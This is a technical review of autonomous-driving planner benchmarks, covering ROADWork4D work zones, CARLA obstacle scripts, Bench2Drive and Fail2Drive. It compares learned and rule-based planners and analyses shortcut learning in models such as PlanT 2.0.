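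The first two columns of results below are for recorded traffic that does not react to the ego vehicle. The last two are for traffic that does react and for scenes from which Ghosh and colleagues removed all moving road users.

| Planner | Type | Score | Scenes with a collision | Score, reactive traffic | Score, no traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | Learned | 17.7 | 4.3% | 18.0 | 18.3 |
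| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 24.0 | 51.8% | 31.3 | 32.2 |
| Pluto | Learned | 32.7 | 10.5% | 40.3 | 31.0 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 53.0 | 2.2% | 53.7 | 56.4 |
| Pluto hybrid | Learned and rules | 57.5 | 4.7% | 59.7 | 62.2 |

PlanTF and Diffusion Planner have similarly low scores but fail in opposite ways. PlanTF hits little because it barely moves, scoring about 30 out of 100 for progress. It drives well in ordinary nuPlan scenes, scoring 86.48 in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (2023), the paper that introduced it.

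Diffusion Planner keeps driving and crashes in more than half of the scenes. It still hits static objects in 35.7% of scenes when every moving road user is removed, so moving traffic is not the main reason for its crashes.

Pluto makes better progress but drives uncomfortably. PDM-Closed rarely hits anything but is too cautious and often makes little progress, as expected of a planner that cannot change lanes. It scores 93 in ordinary nuPlan driving with replayed traffic (*Hybrid Imitation-Learning Motion Planner for Urban Driving*, 2024), 40 points higher than here. The Pluto hybrid has the best balance of progress, comfort and safety, but its score of 57.5 is still more than 30 points below that of the human path in every scene.

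Chance affects these results less than interPlan's, which come from only ten scenes per type. With 2,201 independent scenes, a collision rate of about 50% has a margin of error of roughly two percentage points.

Removing the traffic raised most scores only slightly and lowered Pluto's. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the layout of the work zones is the main difficulty. The test rules out traffic as the main cause, but it leaves both the cones and the rebuilt map in place, so the low scores could come from either. Researchers could separate the two by also removing the cones, or by rebuilding ordinary streets from dashcam video in the same way and testing the planners there. Dash2Sim includes neither comparison, so the 40-point drop for PDM-Closed does not measure how much harder work zones are than ordinary streets.

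### Which lanes count as open

nuPlan normally counts every mapped lane along the route as drivable, even one that cones have closed. Ghosh and colleagues call their stricter rule, which allows only the lane segments close to the human driver's route, channel sensitivity. If cones close the right-hand lane and the driver moves left, a planner that stays to the right leaves the drivable area.

The scores above use the strict rule. This table compares them with the scores under nuPlan's usual rule, again with non-reactive traffic.

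| Planner | Score, human driver's lanes only | Score, all mapped lanes | Difference | Left drivable area, human driver's lanes only | Left drivable area, all mapped lanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF | 17.7 | 22.9 | 5.2 | 18.0% | 5.3% |
| Diffusion Planner | 24.0 | 30.9 | 6.9 | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Pluto | 32.7 | 43.0 | 10.3 | 23.4% | 4.3% |
| PDM-Closed | 53.0 | 57.4 | 4.4 | 27.3% | 9.4% |
| Pluto hybrid | 57.5 | 68.8 | 11.3 | 17.8% | 1.2% |

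Both versions of Pluto lose the most points under the strict rule. Ghosh and colleagues suggest this is because Pluto takes lane centrelines as input. At a closure, the centreline leads into the closed lane.

PDM-Closed fits this explanation less well, because it also follows centrelines but loses the fewest points of all. Part of the reason may be that it scored badly in the affected scenes under either rule. Opening all the mapped lanes reduced the share of scenes in which it left the drivable area by 17.9 percentage points but raised its average score by only 4.4 points. If nothing else changed, each of those scenes gained about 4.4 / 0.179 = 25 points, compared with 11.3 / 0.166 = 68 points for the Pluto hybrid. PDM-Closed probably made too little progress in those scenes to score well even with every lane open. Testing Pluto without its centrelines would show more directly how much they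 matter.

Under the strict rule, only the lanes the human driver used count as correct. If a road has three lanes in one direction, cones close the right-hand one, and the driver moves to the far left to prepare for a later turn, the rule can treat a planner that correctly uses the middle lane as having left the road. nuPlan's usual rule is too lenient because it treats the closed lane as open. A fair score for the Pluto hybrid is probably between 57.5 and 68.8. The planners rank in the same order under both rules.

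### Training on work zones

Ghosh and colleagues also trained PlanTF on rebuilt scenes from one, three, five, ten and then all 17 cities. Training on even one city improved its score on a test set drawn from all 17. The vehicle moved much further along its route, although at first it left the drivable area more often. Adding more cities reduced those failures by 16.2%.

Trained on all 17 cities, PlanTF scored about the same as Diffusion Planner did without any work-zone training (24.0). This is better than 17.7 but less than half of PDM-Closed's score. Training on work zones taught PlanTF to keep moving, but it still drove poorly in them.

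Most of the improvement came from the first ten cities, and Ghosh and colleagues suggest that variety between cities helps. This is plausible because states and cities add their own work-zone rules to the national standard. However, each added city also brought more training scenes, so the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Training may also have adapted PlanTF to OpenStreetMap lanes and reconstruction errors, which would raise its score without making it better at real work zones.

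### Do rules generalise better than learning?

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that rule-based and hybrid planners generalise better than learned ones, even in work zones. PDM-Closed scored about 20 points more than the best purely learned planner under the strict rule and 14 more under the usual one. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* concluded the opposite in 2023, after PlanTF scored highest on Test14-hard with non-reactive traffic. The paper reported that rule-based planners do well in ordinary scenes but struggle in rare ones.

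Test14-hard uses the same kind of detailed map as the planners' training data, whereas ROADWork4D combines work zones with new cities, a rougher map and imprecisely placed objects. PDM-Closed can follow a centreline on any map that has one, but a trained network may depend on details of the maps it learned from. Some of the learned planners' low scores may therefore come from the change of map. PlanTF's original design also doesn't take static objects as input, so if Ghosh and colleagues used that design, the planner had no information about the cones.

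The scoring also favours caution. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which describes the nuPlan benchmark, acknowledges that under its metrics a planner that avoids collisions and stays on the road can outscore one that drives more like a human. PDM-Closed scored 53.0 in ROADWork4D with nuPlan's usual metrics but only 18 in interPlan's construction zones, where a vehicle that gets stuck scores zero. The scoring rule cannot account for the whole gap, because the lane is always blocked in interPlan but not always in ROADWork4D.

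More realistic traffic would probably not change the result much, because the learned planners in ROADWork4D scored at most 32.2 even with no traffic. *nuPlan-R* (2025), a version of nuPlan in which other cars react more realistically, does raise learned planners' scores, most clearly on Test14-hard.

A stronger objection is that Ghosh and colleagues tested only learned planners that imitate human drivers, which copy bad habits along with good ones. In an example from *Plan-R1* (2025), Pluto and Diffusion Planner both imitate a speeding driver. Plan-R1's own planner also learns from recordings, but it is then trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for following driving rules, and it keeps to the speed limit. The ROADWork4D test included no planner of this kind. Learned planners can also handle closed lanes better than rule-based ones, as the learned part of SAH-Drive did on interPlan.

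The best planner in ROADWork4D combined Pluto, a learned planner, with the rule-based safety mechanism. This raised Pluto's score from 32.7 to 57.5 and cut its collision rate by more than half. The hybrid outscored PDM-Closed by 4.5 points under the strict lane rule and 11.4 under the usual one. In these work zones, rules were most useful for checking the paths of a learned planner that could do more than follow its lane.

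## CARLA's obstacle scenarios: lane closures and slow hazards

Programmers write each type of rare event in CARLA as a script, rather than taking it from edited recordings or rebuilt video. Each script can run at many places in the simulator's artificial towns. The same script can close a lane on a city street in the rain or on a country road at night.

### How a script stages an obstacle

A test route in CARLA is a file that lists the points the ego vehicle has to pass and the events it will meet. For each event, the file specifies a script, a trigger point on the route and parameters such as how far ahead the obstacle stands. When the vehicle reaches the trigger point, the script sets up the event and the traffic around it, and the vehicle has to get past the obstacle.

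CARLA's *Traffic Scenarios* describes these events in general terms, as an obstacle in the lane or a slow-moving hazard at its edge. The release notes for CARLA's scripting software describe individual scripts in more detail, as does *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from those scripts.

| Script | What is in the lane | What the ego vehicle must do |
|---|---|---|
| ConstructionObstacle | Roadworks that take up more of the lane's width than a parked car | Move fully into a lane going the same way |
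| ConstructionObstacleTwoWays | The same roadworks | Use the oncoming lane |
| ParkedObstacle | A parked vehicle blocking part of the lane | Move into a lane going the same way |
| Accident | Several crashed cars, which block a longer stretch | Move into a lane going the same way and stay there longer |
| HazardAtSideLane | A group of cyclists riding slowly along the right-hand side | Brake, or pass next to traffic going the same way |

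ParkedObstacle, Accident and HazardAtSideLane also have two-way versions, which are harder because the vehicle needs a gap in oncoming traffic. Suppose it drives 60 m in the oncoming lane at 10 m/s. That takes 6 seconds, during which an oncoming car at 15 m/s covers 90 m, so the road must be clear for at least 150 m. If crashed cars force the vehicle to stay in the oncoming lane for 100 m, the clear distance must be at least 250 m.

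A vehicle can't simply wait for the event to end. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the software ends the route if the vehicle takes no action for 180 seconds. If it keeps acting but doesn't get past a blockage within four minutes, the software lets it continue with a penalty.

### Bench2Drive's 220 short routes

CARLA's official routes each contain many events. Jia and colleagues report that these routes run for 7 to 10 km and that entrants to the public competition scored below 10 out of 100. Scores that low make it hard to tell which planner is better or which events each one failed.

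The scoring formula also gave entrants a reason to stop early. Suppose a planner hits another vehicle once per kilometre on a 10 km route. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each such collision multiplies the score by 0.60. Stopping after 2 km gives 20 × 0.6² = 7.2, while finishing the route gives 100 × 0.6¹⁰ = 0.6. CARLA changed the formula in March 2025 because, it reports, teams had used this strategy. Under version 2.1, stopping after 2 km gives 8.3 and finishing gives 12.5.

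Jia and colleagues solved the problem with shorter routes. They added five event types to the competition's 39 and built five routes for each of the 44, for a total of 220. Each route is about 150 m long and contains one event, so a failure at roadworks can't lower the score for a later junction. The five routes for each event type differ in town and weather.

Nine of the 44 types, including all the scripts in the table above, involve going round an obstacle. Jia and colleagues group them as "overtaking", and none of the planners they tested in 2024 succeeded on more than 20% of these routes. The best of those planners, DriveAdapter, had an overall driving score of 42.91 and succeeded on 57% of the traffic-sign routes.

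Scores have since risen quickly. *PlanT 2.0* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2025) lists a score of 86.77 for HiP-AD, which drives from simulated sensor data. Some of the general improvement may come from better training data. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that many earlier planners learned from a driving program called Think2Drive, while several newer ones learned from the stronger PDM-Lite.

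### Eight planners under one protocol

In *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (2025, revised 2026), Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues at the University of Southern California compare eight planners under version 2.1 of CARLA's rules.

TransFuser++ (TF++), InterFuser and TCP drive from simulated sensor data. The other five are privileged. PDM-Lite follows hand-written rules, PlanT 2.0 is a network trained to imitate PDM-Lite, and CaRL learned by trial and error. MTR+MPC combines a network that predicts traffic with an optimiser that chooses the steering and acceleration. Diffusion Planner, also tested in ROADWork4D, learned only from nuPlan recordings. Atasever and colleagues converted CARLA's data into Diffusion Planner's usual input format and did not retrain it.

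Gerstenecker and colleagues tested each planner on four older sets of whole routes and on short segments containing one scripted event each. PlanT 2.0 had the highest average on whole routes, 75.1, but scored only 6.7 on ConstructionObstacle and 12.5 on HazardAtSideLane. At least part of that gap comes from the choice of routes. They note that Longest6, one of the four sets, dates from an earlier version of the competition and lacks the newer, harder events.

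TF++ shows a similar gap between types of event. It had the highest average of the eight planners on traffic negotiation, such as turning across oncoming traffic, at 79.3, but averaged 33.7 on the seven obstacle scripts. The highest average on those scripts was PDM-Lite's 35.9.

Scores also differ greatly between obstacle scripts. PlanT 2.0 scored 97.9 on ParkedObstacleTwoWays but 8.9 on ConstructionObstacleTwoWays, although both require it to use the oncoming lane, so it can carry out the basic manoeuvre. Its paths may be too rigid. When Gerstenecker and colleagues moved the vehicle closer to a construction site, PlanT 2.0 did not steer more sharply, and its planned path ran into the obstacle. PDM-Lite had demonstrated almost the same lane change every time, so the network had few examples of any other to learn from.

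### Stopping and crashing

The two parts of the driving score, route completion and the penalty factor, help distinguish a planner that stopped from one that crashed. The table lists the planners by their average on whole routes. PDM-Lite's two penalty factors are approximations, calculated by dividing its score by its route completion.

| Planner | Whole routes, score | Construction, completed | Construction, factor | Construction, score | Slow hazard, completed | Slow hazard, factor | Slow hazard, score |
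|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 | 75.1 | 26.0% | 0.26 | 6.7 | 99.5% | 0.13 | 12.5 |
| CaRL | 74.4 | 66.1% | 0.52 | 34.2 | 100% | 0.46 | 46.5 |
| PDM-Lite | 72.0 | 71.7% | 0.57 | 41.1 | 15.7% | 0.52 | 8.2 |
| TF++ | 53.6 | 23.0% | 0.54 | 12.4 | 40.9% | 0.62 | 25.8 |
| Diffusion Planner | 27.6 | 67.1% | 0.14 | 9.0 | 99.1% | 0.93 | 92.0 |
| InterFuser | 25.4 | 12.6% | 0.28 | 3.7 | 30.2% | 0.28 | 9.2 |
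| TCP | 21.9 | 3.3% | 0.36 | 1.1 | 43.0% | 0.19 | 8.2 |
| MTR+MPC | 20.4 | 100% | 0.33 | 33.1 | 100% | 0.24 | 23.9 |

At the construction site, PlanT 2.0 covered about a quarter of the route. It probably hit things repeatedly and then got stuck, because its penalty factor of 0.26 is too low for a cautious stop alone. CARLA adds a penalty of up to 0.4 for slow driving each time the vehicle completes a quarter of the route, and 0.4 if it exceeds the four-minute limit. With only those penalties, the factor would be at least 1 / (1 + 0.4 + 0.4) = 0.56. A factor of 0.26 corresponds to total penalties of about 2.8. The remaining 2 would equal about three collisions, at 0.6 for a static object or 0.7 for a vehicle, although driving off the road also lowers the factor.

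PlanT 2.0 did not stop at all in the slow-hazard scenario. It completed nearly the whole route, but its factor of 0.13 corresponds to penalties totalling about 6.7. The maximum penalties for slow driving in all four quarters, plus one time-out, would account for only about 2 of that. The remaining 4.7 is equivalent to nearly seven vehicle collisions, so PlanT 2.0 most likely drove into the cyclists instead of slowing down or going round them.

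TF++ failed differently at the construction site. It completed 23% of the route with penalties of about 0.85, slightly more than the penalty for one collision, so it seems to have hit something about once and gone no further. MTR+MPC completed every construction route, but with penalties of about 2. Atasever and colleagues explain that it keeps close to the points that mark the route and has no full set of traffic rules. It still scored 33.1, nearly three times as much as TF++, because it finished the routes despite several faults.

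Diffusion Planner, which was not trained in CARLA, scored highest with the slow hazard. It passed with hardly any faults and scored 92.0, though it averaged only 27.6 on whole routes. The hazard can therefore be passed under this protocol, so a broken script cannot explain all of the others' low scores.

The Accident results are harder to interpret. All eight planners completed between 45.7% and 53.4% of the route, although they work very differently. MTR+MPC stopped at 45.7% without any faults, while PlanT 2.0 reached 50.0% with a factor of 0.26. InterFuser had the highest score, 51.4, with almost no faults over about half the route. Something about the segments may have ended every run near the same point, for example a blockage that no planner could pass or a mistake in how the team cut the routes. These scores are a poor measure of how well a planner can drive around an accident.

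### Conflicting results for PDM-Lite

PDM-Lite's low scores are surprising because, according to *DriveLM* (2023), it is meant to handle all 38 event types in version 2.0 of the competition, including these. It plans a path along the route, predicts how nearby road users will move over the next two seconds and uses IDM to choose a speed. PlanT 2.0 and several other planners learned by imitating it.

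Atasever and colleagues report 41.1 for PDM-Lite on ConstructionObstacle and 8.2 on HazardAtSideLane. Gerstenecker and colleagues, by contrast, list a Bench2Drive score of 97.02 for PDM-Lite and a success rate of 92.27% (203 of 220 routes). They took those figures from Zimmerlin and colleagues, who had found problems in PDM-Lite's design and may have tested an improved version.

These numbers conflict less than they seem to. Bench2Drive has only five routes for each script. If PDM-Lite scored 41.1 and 8.2 on those ten routes and 100 everywhere else, its average would be

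(210 × 100 + 5 × 41.1 + 5 × 8.2) / 220 = 96.6

That is within half a point of the published score. The *FAQ* for LEAD, an open-source CARLA driving project, puts the usual variation between Bench2Drive runs at one to two points. A score of 97 therefore does not show that PDM-Lite can pass either obstacle.

The conflict is clearer across all seven obstacle scripts, where PDM-Lite averaged 35.9. By the same calculation, 35 routes at 35.9 would limit the overall score to 89.8, seven points below the published score. On CARLA's 20 official validation routes, which have a mean length of 12.4 km and contain 36 types of event, PDM-Lite completed an average of 92.35% of each route. It would be unlikely to get that far if it regularly got stuck behind cyclists after 15.7% of a short segment.

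The longer routes also make length an unlikely cause. The penalty formula cannot explain much either. One collision with a vehicle multiplies the score by 0.60 under version 2.0 and by 0.59 under version 2.1, and the newer version penalizes repeated faults less. Neither formula affects how far the vehicle gets, and 15.7% completion limits the score to 15.7.

The treatment of slow driving could explain part of the gap at the construction site. Version 2.1 counts it in the driving score. Bench2Drive reports it separately, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), although Bench2Drive's original penalties included one for driving too slowly. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) reports that the usual Bench2Drive protocol also allows more time and gives the same model a higher score. *CaRL* (2025)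 found that PDM-Lite averaged only 12.5 km/h on a version of Longest6 and collected many penalties for slow driving. In the worst case, four such penalties at 0.4 each would reduce an otherwise faultless drive to 100 / 2.6 ≈ 38 under version 2.1, compared with 100 on Bench2Drive.

The number of test segments may also affect the scores. Atasever and colleagues do not report how many they used for each script, and some results suggest very few. In one traffic-negotiation script, four planners each completed exactly 14.6% of the route. If a script had only two or three segments, one badly placed obstacle could account for most of a score.

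A difference in software is the most plausible single cause. PDM-Lite takes information about the scripted events directly from the competition software, and *CaRL* notes that no existing perception system supplies this information. The LEAD project similarly uses a modified copy of the software for its expert driver. If the Southern California team ran PDM-Lite with the standard version, the planner may not have received the locations of some obstacles or the information it needed to respond to them.

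PlanT 2.0's results support this explanation, because the model does not depend on such information and its results agree better. If it repeated its seven obstacle scores on Bench2Drive and scored 100 on everything else there, it would average 89.3. Gerstenecker and colleagues measured 92.4, and they report that obstacles caused many of its failures on that benchmark. A general fault in the team's set-up is less likely, since PDM-Lite scored 64.0 on Longest6, not far from the 73 reported in *CaRL*.

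However, PDM-Lite completed every ParkedObstacleTwoWays route in the same comparison, so it could still go round at least some obstacles. It is still unclear why it used the oncoming lane to pass a parked car but stopped so early near the cyclists. Running one copy of PDM-Lite on both sets of routes and publishing every fault would probably settle the question. Both sets should also be run on the same version of Bench2Drive, since *ROSE-Drive* (2026) reports results for versions 0.0.3 and 0.0.4 separately.

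### Training and testing on the same scripts

Bench2Drive's training data is a larger weakness than its scoring, because obstacles are much more common in it than in ordinary driving. The official training set has 10,000 short clips, spread evenly over the same 44 types of event as the test, or about 227 clips per type. In about 2,000 of them, a fifth of the set, the vehicle has to go round something.

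Other training sets have the same problem. For *SimLingo*, Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut CARLA's official routes into pieces around single events and added extra copies of the pieces with rarer events. They varied the weather and changed the distance at which events appear by up to 10%. A closed lane may start at 55 m instead of 50 m, but the roadworks still come from the same script.

The towns are often in the planners' training data as well. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* therefore describes Bench2Drive as more of a "training" benchmark and compares it to running a robotaxi only in a mapped area.

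Gerstenecker and colleagues measured how much familiarity with a town can help. On the official validation routes, which are in Town13, PlanT 2.0 scored 28.6 on a version of the driving score adjusted for long routes. When it was trained without Town13, it scored 13.4. Familiarity may not account for the whole drop, because Town13 supplied almost 40% of the training data and the remaining data was less varied. The version trained without Town13 had still trained on the scenario scripts.

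A high score on a scripted obstacle may therefore mean that a planner can identify which part of the road is open, or only that it recognises CARLA's roadworks and repeats the lane change that usually follows. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) separates these two explanations by changing the obstacle and keeping the road the same.

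## Fail2Drive: the same road with the obstacle changed

Fail2Drive, which Gerstenecker and colleagues released in April 2026, consists of 100 pairs of short CARLA routes. The two routes in a pair share a road, starting point, traffic and destination. One might contain CARLA's usual roadworks, with a warning sign and a row of cones, while the other has the same roadworks without the sign. If a model passes the first and crashes on the second, the missing sign is the most likely cause.

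Comparing success rates on the standard and altered routes shows how much the changes affect each system. HiP-AD and PlanT 2.0 have similar success rates on the altered routes, at 56.7% and 58.0%, but on the standard routes HiP-AD succeeds 70.7% of the time and PlanT 2.0 85.0%. The changes therefore lower HiP-AD's success rate by 14 percentage points and PlanT 2.0's by 27. They account for roughly a third of HiP-AD's failures on the altered routes and almost two-thirds of PlanT 2.0's.

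The routes average 219 m and are spread across Town13, a large CARLA map with housing, industry and countryside. PlanT 2.0 was trained in that town, but this should help it on both routes of a pair, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The benchmark's rules forbid training on the new events and objects but allow pretraining on general images and text, because nobody could trace everything in a large model's training data.

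### The 17 types of change

Gerstenecker and colleagues created 17 classes of altered event and grouped them by the response they require.

| Required response | Class | Altered route | Standard route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer round something unfamiliar | BadParking | Parked vehicle at an unusual angle or position | Usual parked vehicle |
| | ConstructionPermutations | Roadworks with parts removed or replaced | Usual roadworks |
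| | CustomObstacle | New objects in the lane | Parked vehicle or usual roadworks |
| Slow down or stop for something unfamiliar | ObscuredStop | Partly covered stop sign | Clean stop sign |
| | HardBrakeNoLights | Car ahead brakes hard without brake lights | Same car with brake lights |
| | RightOfWay | Ordinary vehicle takes the ego vehicle's priority | Emergency vehicle does so |
| | Animals | Animal crosses the road | Pedestrian crosses |
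| | PedestrianOtherBlocker | Pedestrian steps out from behind a new object | Pedestrian steps out from behind a usual object |
| Do something rarely seen in training | ConstructionPedestrian | Pedestrian crosses as the vehicle passes roadworks | Roadworks only |
| | PedestriansOnRoad | Pedestrians walk along the lane | No event |
| | FullyBlocked | Trucks, vans or hay bales block the whole road | No event |
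| | Wall | Wall across the road, usually with a picture of a road on it | No event |
| Carry on as normal | RightConstruction | Roadworks to the right, clear of the vehicle's path | No event |
| | OppositeConstruction | Roadworks in the opposite lane | No event |
| | ImageOnObject | Picture of a child or a red light on a bus stop or advertisement | No picture |
| | PassableObstacles | Objects on or near the road that leave the path clear | No objects |
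| | PedestrianCrowd | Crowd standing on the pavement | No crowd |

In FullyBlocked and Wall, the obstacle disappears after 60 seconds. A vehicle that stops and waits can then finish the route, so the test rewards a safe stop, unlike interPlan's construction zones.

The pairing is weaker for FullyBlocked, Wall and PedestriansOnRoad, because their standard routes contain no event. A model might fail behind walking pedestrians because its training included no pedestrians in a lane, or because it is bad at following anything slow. A comparison with an empty road can't separate those explanations. Comparing the pedestrian route with one that has a slow cyclist instead would have been more informative.

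Gerstenecker and colleagues checked that the new scenes are solvable by adding rules for them to PDM-Lite, CARLA's rule-based expert. The extended version, PDMLite-F2D, scored 94.6 out of 100 on the altered routes and 96.3 on the standard ones, on a combined measure explained below. Nearly all the scenes therefore leave enough room and time for a correct response. However, the expert has privileged access to the simulator's state and its designers knew which events were coming, so its success does not show that a camera-based model could do the same.

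An expert failure is also poor evidence that a scene is impossible. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) reused Fail2Drive's software and its expert to build scenes that varied one measurement at a time. In one set, a vending machine stuck out into the lane but always left at least 2.32 m for a car 1.84 m wide. The expert hit the machine in all 36 runs.

### Results for seven learned models

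Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models and ran each three times with different random seeds. TF++ combines a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. PlanT 2.0 is privileged, and the other five models use only cameras.

| Model | Input | Success, standard routes | Success, altered routes | Relative change in success | Relative change in driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
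| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | −19.7% | −0.8% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | −24.0% | −7.4% |
| Orion | Six cameras, language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | −11.5% | −3.4% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | −19.8% | −9.4% |
| SimLingo | One camera, language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | −30.6% | −13.2% |
| TF++ | Camera and lidar | 78.5% | 61.1% | −22.2% | −9.5% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | −31.8% | −16.5% |
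| PDMLite-F2D (expert) | Positions from the simulator | 97.0% | 95.3% | −1.8% | −1.7% |

The average success rate of the seven learned models falls from 63% to 48%, and their average relative drop is 22.8%. Their driving scores fall by only 8.6% on average, because a vehicle that hits an obstacle and finishes the route keeps part of its score. TCP's driving score barely changes, although its success rate falls by about a fifth.

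For individual events, Gerstenecker and colleagues mostly report the harmonic mean of the driving score (DS) and the success rate (SR):

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

For example, TF++ has a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1% on the altered routes, so its harmonic mean is 67.5. If no run succeeds, the harmonic mean is 0 even when the driving score is 60. A fall to 0 means that every run failed, but not necessarily that the vehicle stopped at the start or crashed immediately.

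Weak models are of little use for studying the effect of a change. UniAD's harmonic mean was 84% higher for steering round unfamiliar obstacles than on the standard routes, but both scores were low, at about 13 and 7. Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore base their detailed analysis on HiP-AD, SimLingo, TF++ and PlanT 2.0, which all scored above 70 on the standard routes.

These four lost an average of 53.6% on events that require new behaviour and 33.6% on unfamiliar obstacles to steer round, but only 7.2% on unfamiliar reasons to slow down or stop. HiP-AD and TF++ often react correctly to deer and zebras, whose legs resemble a pedestrian's, but are more likely to miss pigs and crocodiles.

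### Roadworks without signs or cones

Removing the main warning sign from the roadworks reduced TF++'s harmonic mean from 33.15 to 0. The score of SimLingo, which has no lidar, fell less, from 75.74 to 56.12. Gerstenecker and colleagues take this as evidence that TF++ had learned the pattern that CARLA's standard roadworks produce in lidar data. TF++ already performed badly with the sign in place, so removing it changed the outcome of relatively few runs.

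The result for PlanT 2.0 is clearer. It scored 100 on the standard roadworks and 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the cones and left the large warning sign in the road. PlanT 2.0 did not have to recognise the sign in a camera image, because the simulator supplied the sign's position.

The training data helps explain this. PlanT 2.0 receives each object as a box with a position, size, direction and speed. Gerstenecker and colleagues, who introduced the model in 2025, report that all the static objects in its training data came from construction scenes, which always contained both a sign and cones. The model could therefore learn to change lanes whenever cones were present, without learning that a sign in the lane is also an obstacle.

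Unfamiliar obstacles were difficult for all four models. In CustomObstacle, HiP-AD scored 11.4, PlanT 2.0 11.7, SimLingo 11.9 and TF++ 22.8. Many of the obstacles were large and clearly visible. In one example, TF++'s lidar data clearly contained the object, but the model did not mark it as an obstacle. Many of the new objects came from the same source as CARLA's original ones, so unfamiliar graphics are unlikely to account for the whole drop.

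BadParking placed familiar vehicles at unusual angles. HiP-AD and TF++ often predicted the usual angle whatever the actual one. TF++ still got past some of these vehicles because a small sideways movement was enough. Such a successful run can hide a perception error that would matter on a narrower road.

### Blocked roads and pedestrians in the lane

In FullyBlocked, the correct response is to stop and wait, but none of the four models did so reliably. PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its score, the most of the four, even though it receives object positions. TF++ lost the least, 26.7%. One of its crashes was a planning failure, since it correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to continue at full speed.

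All four models' scores fell from around 100 to 0 in the Wall scenes. Four of the five walls show a picture of a road, and SimLingo followed the road in one of these pictures and identified a vehicle in it. The pictures cannot explain every failure, because a score of 0 means that the models also failed at the fifth wall, which is plain brick. TF++ also failed despite its lidar, which measures the distance to the wall whatever is printed on it.

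In PedestriansOnRoad, a small group walks ahead of the ego vehicle in its lane and sometimes pauses. The vehicle has to follow at a safe distance or overtake when there is room. SimLingo's harmonic mean fell from 98.5 on the empty road to 19.7, and it hit the pedestrians in 87% of runs. It slowed down, but the text it generates while driving often described a car or cyclist that was not there. The other models also tended to drive too close and collide when the group paused, while HiP-AD sometimes tried to overtake, with mixed success.

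PlanT 2.0 may have had a more basic problem with the pauses, because its original design includes pedestrians in the input only while they are moving. Gerstenecker and colleagues added this filter to prevent a deadlock in which the vehicle waits for a pedestrian who is scripted to wait for the vehicle. If the Fail2Drive test kept the filter, a pedestrian who stopped in the lane would have disappeared from the model's input.

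### Swerving round harmless objects

Some models also avoided things that were not in their way. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around roadworks to the right of its path, as if the cones stood in its lane. In the same situation, SimLingo slowed and prepared to move left but usually carried on. PlanT 2.0 also swerved widely round a single mailbox on the centre line that did not block its path.

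The mailbox is useful evidence about what PlanT 2.0 learned because, like CARLA's cones, it is a small static object, and it stood roughly where a cone might stand in the standard roadworks. The swerve also shows that at least some objects from outside construction scenes reached the model's input, so its failures with unfamiliar obstacles were probably not all due to missing input data.

The scores barely reflect this behaviour. PlanT 2.0 still had a harmonic mean of 82.9 on events that required no response, and SimLingo had 86.8. An unnecessary swerve lowers the score only if it leads to a collision or another fault, although on a real road it could put the vehicle in front of oncoming traffic. Both models drove about 10% more slowly on average than on the standard routes.

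Bulat and colleagues found a similar overreaction in TFv6, a newer relative of TF++. They placed a vending machine and two bins at the roadside and moved them into the road step by step. TFv6 did not pass them in 20 of 36 runs, including some in which nothing stuck out into its lane.

### Shortcuts or an understanding of free space

Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations such as "a construction sign means change lanes". They call these associations shortcuts because a model can use them to handle CARLA's standard events without working out which parts of the road are free. A model with this shortcut would hit an obstacle that comes without the usual sign or cones, and it would swerve when the cones stand somewhere harmless, and PlanT 2.0 did both.

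The team had already found signs of this in 2025 with open-loop tests. Gerstenecker and colleagues edited the objects in a construction scene that PlanT 2.0 received as input, then recorded the path it proposed. When they moved the roadworks to the opposite lane, the model still planned to go round them in its own lane. It also adjusted its path for roadworks beside the road. When they removed the cones but left the sign in the lane, it planned to drive straight ahead. Fail2Drive confirmed that these plans also cause failures when the model drives.

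The 2025 tests also revealed a shortcut in how PlanT 2.0 decides to overtake. Gerstenecker and colleagues rotated the ego vehicle behind an obstacle while oncoming traffic blocked the way past. At an angle of about 10 to 15 degrees, the model's planned speed abruptly rose to normal driving speed. PDM-Lite, the expert whose driving it copied, only begins to turn when the road is clear, and the training data contained only successful drives. In that data, a vehicle that had started to turn could therefore always continue safely, and the model apparently learned to treat its own angle as a sign that the road was clear.

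CARLA's standard tests do little to discourage shortcuts. PlanT 2.0 normally receives a simple map of the surrounding lanes. Gerstenecker and colleagues found that the model's driving score on Bench2Drive was 92.4 with the map and 93.3 without it, a difference well within the variation between training runs. A model can evidently pass many of those tests with little information about where the road is.

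It is less certain that camera-based models rely on shortcuts. A model that doesn't detect a hay bale will hit it even if it has learned to drive only into free space. Fail2Drive scores only the driving, so perception and planning errors usually look the same in the results. PlanT 2.0 provides the strongest evidence of shortcuts because it avoids most of this problem.

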